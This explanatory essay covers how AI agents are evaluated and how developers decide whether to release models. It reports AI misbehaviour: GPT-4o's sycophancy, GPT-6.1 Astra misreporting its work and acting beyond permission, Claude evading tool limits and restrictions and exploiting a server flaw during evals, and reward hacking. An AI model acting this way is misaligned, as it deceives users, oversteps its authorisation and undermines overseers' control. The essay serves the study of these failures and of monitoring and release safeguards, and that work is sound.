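- GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than GPT-5.4 at high effort for the same 97.4% accuracy.
- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two harnesses, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Every task was solvable in at least one of the harnesses tested.
- Agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it succeeded 95.2% of the time. Those that gave up on the original code and rewrote it succeeded 67.8% of the time, though the rewritten tasks may also have been harder.

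Nadgir and colleagues ran each of five models five more times. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, which fits the objection about capability. But with success rates this close to 100%, the formula would produce that pattern almost automatically.

The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and no agent's confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. Their confidence fell when more of their commands had failed, although these failures were unrelated to the final result. If a company sent every low-confidence case to a person for review, reviewers would mostly be checking correct work.

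Finally, the researchers tested whether agents help people do the same kind of work. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers in machine learning and social science, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. Each condition had 25 sessions of up to three hours. Working alone took 2.11 times as long. The true speedup may be larger, because five solo sessions ran out of time and none of the sessions with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it.

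In this case, a high benchmark score coincided with a real benefit, but the experiment measured speed and had no verified answers to check the reproductions against. The participants were study authors with experience in such tasks.

### Time horizons at different levels of success

METR's time horizon expresses ability in human working time instead of a percentage. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt most of the tasks, so that METR knows how long each one takes. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

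P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80% success.

According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.81, and extrapolating the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and the estimates would be sensitive to any broken ones. Still, the extrapolation shows how much the required success rate matters to someone who wants to leave an agent unattended.

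An agent with a given time horizon can have different chances of success on tasks of the same length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of someone's job. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations and other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic grader.

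For the newest models, even the time horizon on METR's own tasks is uncertain. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the task suite it used until autumn 2026. METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only five of that suite's 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

Independent analyses suggest that METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human times to the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR measured were systematically faster or slower than typical workers.

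The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### What the critics and defenders say

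Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time-horizon charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published time horizons based on real tasks inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The gap is large, but METR didn't measure the larger numbers. They come from a formula that converts each model's score on a general capabilities index into a METR horizon. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the conversion rather than from the difference between tidy and messy tasks. Even if the formula overstated the horizons by a factor of five, the gap would still be more than sixfold.

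Cotra, who works at METR, instead concludes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that a forecast from January 2026 was much too cautious. The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours, and Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra doesn't take the exact number literally. Cotra still considers METR's benchmarks some of the hardest and best for software and machine-learning engineering, and thinks human working time is the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive.

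METR has since made its tasks longer and more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed evals for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the way reasoning models learn, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer.

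### Do people finish their work faster?

METR has also tested AI tools by randomly deciding, for each task, whether a developer may use them. The developers were experienced open-source contributors who chose tasks from their own projects. Negative numbers in the table mean they finished faster with AI. All figures come from METR (2026).

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
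|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The slowdown in early 2025 surprised METR, partly because leading models could already complete about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The later merge study offers a partial explanation, because code that passes the tests may still need a lot of work. Developers also know their own projects well, so it is harder for an agent to save them time.

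The later results look better but are hard to interpret. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and one completed none of the tasks meant to be done without AI. The cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. The trial therefore lost many of the cases where AI would have helped most. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took.

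*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this in the remaining data. The speedup was 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI. If developers held back many more tasks of that kind, the full effect would be larger than the trial shows.

METR's February 2026 progress report says the new data suggest a material speedup from recent models. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, so this conclusion depends on the missing tasks and what developers told METR as well as the measured times.

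People's estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, around the time METR's trial measured a slowdown. The two groups were different and value isn't the same as speed, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about self-reports. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

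### Evidence from real use

Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI's public Codex project had accepted between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor's accepted work would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. Because the project's reviewers approved every change, these records are a closer measure of real usefulness than a test score. But the time estimates come from models, and the data don't show how much time contributors spent directing and correcting the AI.

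METR has also studied AI's contribution to research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

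Companies with their own products can use production monitoring to collect evidence that no benchmark provides. They sample real conversations or agent runs and check them for failures. If an agent handles 20,000 conversations a day and fails badly in 0.1% of them, there are about 20 bad failures a day to find. OpenAI learned from monitoring that GPT-5.4's "calculator hacking" was far more common than the company had forecast. Unlike an eval, monitoring finds a failure only after it has reached a user.

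An A/B test randomly gives some users the new version of an agent and others the old one, then compares the results. Both groups bring real requests at the same time, so a change in what customers want doesn't distort the comparison. To detect a fall in failures from 10% to 8% with the usual error rates, a company would need about 3,200 independent conversations in each group. The company also has to choose the right measure, because an agent that grants every refund would score well on customer satisfaction alone.

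User reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure, but they come late and only from people who notice something wrong. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada customer who asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for travel to a funeral. The chatbot said that customers could claim the discount after travelling, so the customer bought a full-price ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this, but the customer had no reason to complain until the airline refused the claim. A tribunal later ordered the airline to pay damages.

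## Deciding whether to release a model

A company also needs a way to stop a bad model before it reaches users. It can use many of the evals that guided training, but it has to interpret the results differently.

### How a release differs from an experiment

In an experiment, a team compares two options and drops the worse one. A wrong choice wastes computing time, but a later experiment may correct it. Before a release, the team has to consider everything the model does, including behaviour nobody meant to change, and often has to decide by a date the company has already planned around.

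The two possible mistakes also have unequal costs. Let p be the probability that the new model has a serious fault, H the cost of releasing it with that fault, and D the cost of delaying a sound model. Releasing it makes sense only if

pH < (1 − p)D, or p < D / (D + H)

If the harm (H) would be 20 times as bad as the delay (D), the company should hold the model back once the chance of a fault exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Nobody can put exact numbers on H and D, but the formula shows why a company may be right to delay a model that is probably fine.

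Teams set thresholds in advance because a team close to launch can easily decide that a failed test didn't matter. Some thresholds apply to dangerous abilities, where a higher score makes release harder. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of cybersecurity ability the company classes as "Critical".

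A developer can release a model to selected partners first, instead of releasing it to everyone or holding it back. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have done this, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### A release gate

A release gate is a set of conditions that a model must meet before the public can use it. A typical gate sets minimum scores for the most important behaviours and limits how far any other score may fall below the current model's. It also includes a review in which people try the model, read transcripts and can object to problems that the scores don't cover.

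Suppose a company wants to replace its customer service agent and tests both versions on 1,000 conversations for each measure.

| Measure | Current agent | New agent | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests resolved | 78.0% | 86.0% | At most 3 points lower | Pass |
| Replies with a suitable tone | 81.0% | 88.0% | At most 3 points lower | Pass |
| Policy questions answered correctly | 90.0% | 93.0% | At most 3 points lower | Pass |
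| Identity verified before a refund | 99.6% | 97.0% | At least 99.5% | Fail |
| Average | 87.2% | 91.0% | None | |

The average rises by almost 4 points, but the new agent skips the identity check 7.5 times as often. At 2,000 refunds a day, it would pay out about 60 without the check, compared with 8 for the current agent. The 2.6-point drop in the identity check rate is within the 3-point limit for the other measures, so only the required minimum stops the release.

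The gate also has to specify how certain the result must be. The current agent failed four of its 1,000 identity tests, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.9%. If the company required 95% confidence that an agent meets the minimum, even the current agent would not pass the gate.

A limit on regressions can produce false alarms when a suite has many evals. If the limit is two standard errors, a model that is no worse than the current one will fail a given eval by chance 2.3% of the time, and will fail at least one of 20 independent evals 37% of the time. With a limit of three standard errors, the chance of failing at least one falls to 2.7%, but a real drop of three standard errors goes undetected half the time. Running more trials per eval reduces both problems. Rerunning a failed eval until the model passes does not reduce them, so the team should decide beforehand how many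 reruns to allow.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

An OpenAI update at that time went through offline evals of skills and personality, safety evals, hands-on testing by experts and an A/B test with a small number of users. The safety evals could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its evals of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release, and it had no sycophancy eval in the process.

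The offline evals generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and the testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

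The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because one of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had been trained with a new reward based on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please users would do well on that measure even if its advice had become worse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

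The episode also showed that testing changes one at a time can miss problems that appear when they are combined. The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A team therefore has to test the combined model as if it were new, even when each change has passed its own tests.

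OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Even a few days of exposure mattered, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI.

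OpenAI then changed its review process. It promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch
- block launches because of qualitative concerns even when A/B results look good
- add evals for sycophancy
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

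Seventeen months later, OpenAI held back a more capable model because of its behaviour. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

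The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it had done poorly on alignment tests and was worse than its predecessor on deception and "scope authorization". It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It would also continue with a task without asking for permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

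*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters and CNA, 2026) repeats the Journal's story. The decision is therefore well established, but the details of the tests come mainly from one interview.

The reports describe the results without giving scores, naming the evals or stating the standard the model had to meet. Outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a minimum that OpenAI had set in advance or whether people judged a mixed set of results unacceptable. They also can't tell how large the regression was. GPT-6 Astra had never gone beyond its permitted target in OpenAI's ExploitGym test, so even a low failure rate would be a regression.

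The delay may have done OpenAI little harm. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. When a replacement is only weeks away, D in the formula is small and it is easier to be cautious, but the same fast schedule leaves less time to test each model.

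OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day as the Journal's story, proposes a requirement that would apply long before release. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI considers that standard a distant goal.

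OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for three stages: closed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when employees use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's use of fixed evals, monitoring, and audits that deliberately put the model under pressure, as well as the limits of this evidence, including evaluation awareness.

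When a company holds back a model, it can use that model's failures to improve the evals it uses to decide whether to release the next one. For example, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then turned the failures into new evals. Improving the model's results on these evals also made it behave more safely in production.

### When the eval itself does harm

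A release gate protects users only from a finished model, but an agent with internet access can affect other people while the company is still testing it.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude had taken without its developers intending them:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
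- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evals.

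Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the four incidents in its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those incidents, a misconfiguration had connected the models' tests to the internet, which let the models gain access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 runs affected real people or organisations in the AISI test of Claude Mythos 5, where internet access was deliberate.

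An offline copy of a website can show whether an agent would submit a form it shouldn't, but the agent may meet situations on the open web that the copy doesn't include. A team that needs live access can treat the eval as a small release, with its own limits on what the agent may do and someone able to stop it. The changes in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) include a live check that can block an action, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI trains its models offline and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

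### Should numbers or people have the veto?

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake with GPT-4o was letting automated evals and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. Human testers can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, and they give some protection when a team has adjusted a model until it passes a familiar set of tests.

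But without a written threshold, people can more easily let a launch date or a rival's new model sway them into overlooking a problem, and nobody can check later whether they applied their own standard. Their impressions can also be too vague to act on. The GPT-4o testers didn't identify sycophancy, so OpenAI wouldn't have known exactly what to fix. And their warning became famous because it was right, but testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

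A warning doesn't have to be right most of the time to justify a delay. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault, and testers raise concerns about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. After a warning, the probability of a fault is

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%

About five in six of the testers' warnings are false alarms, so the probability of harm after a warning is about 17%. If the harm would be 20 times as bad as a delay, the company should hold the update back whenever the probability is above 4.8%. When the testers raise no concerns, the probability is 1.3%, and the company can release the update.

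These numbers are a reason to let either a missed threshold or the testers' concerns stop a release on their own. OpenAI's promise to block launches over qualitative concerns gives testers some of this power. The drawback is that a fifth of the sound updates in the example would be late. A company can shorten the delay by turning the testers' concern into a quick eval. OpenAI could have compared the old and new versions of GPT-4o on a few hundred conversations in which the user was wrong or about to do something rash. Managers who want to release a model that has missed a threshold should have to change the threshold in writing and apply the new one to later models too.

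The people who built a model have an interest in releasing it, so it also matters who assesses it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Outside assessors may see problems that employees miss, but they can stop a release only if the company has given them that power.

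Governments have also begun to influence these decisions. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. A month earlier, OpenAI (2026) had published a framework that explains how its safety practices fit new rules in California and the European Union.

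Some faults will get past both the evals and the testers. OpenAI doesn't expect its method of replaying real conversations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If 500 million people each sent ten messages a week, a fault at that rate would appear 25,000 times a week, and a small group of testers would probably never see it. A gradual rollout limits how many people encounter such a fault. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also restore the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Ai2 can't do this with Olmo, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it.
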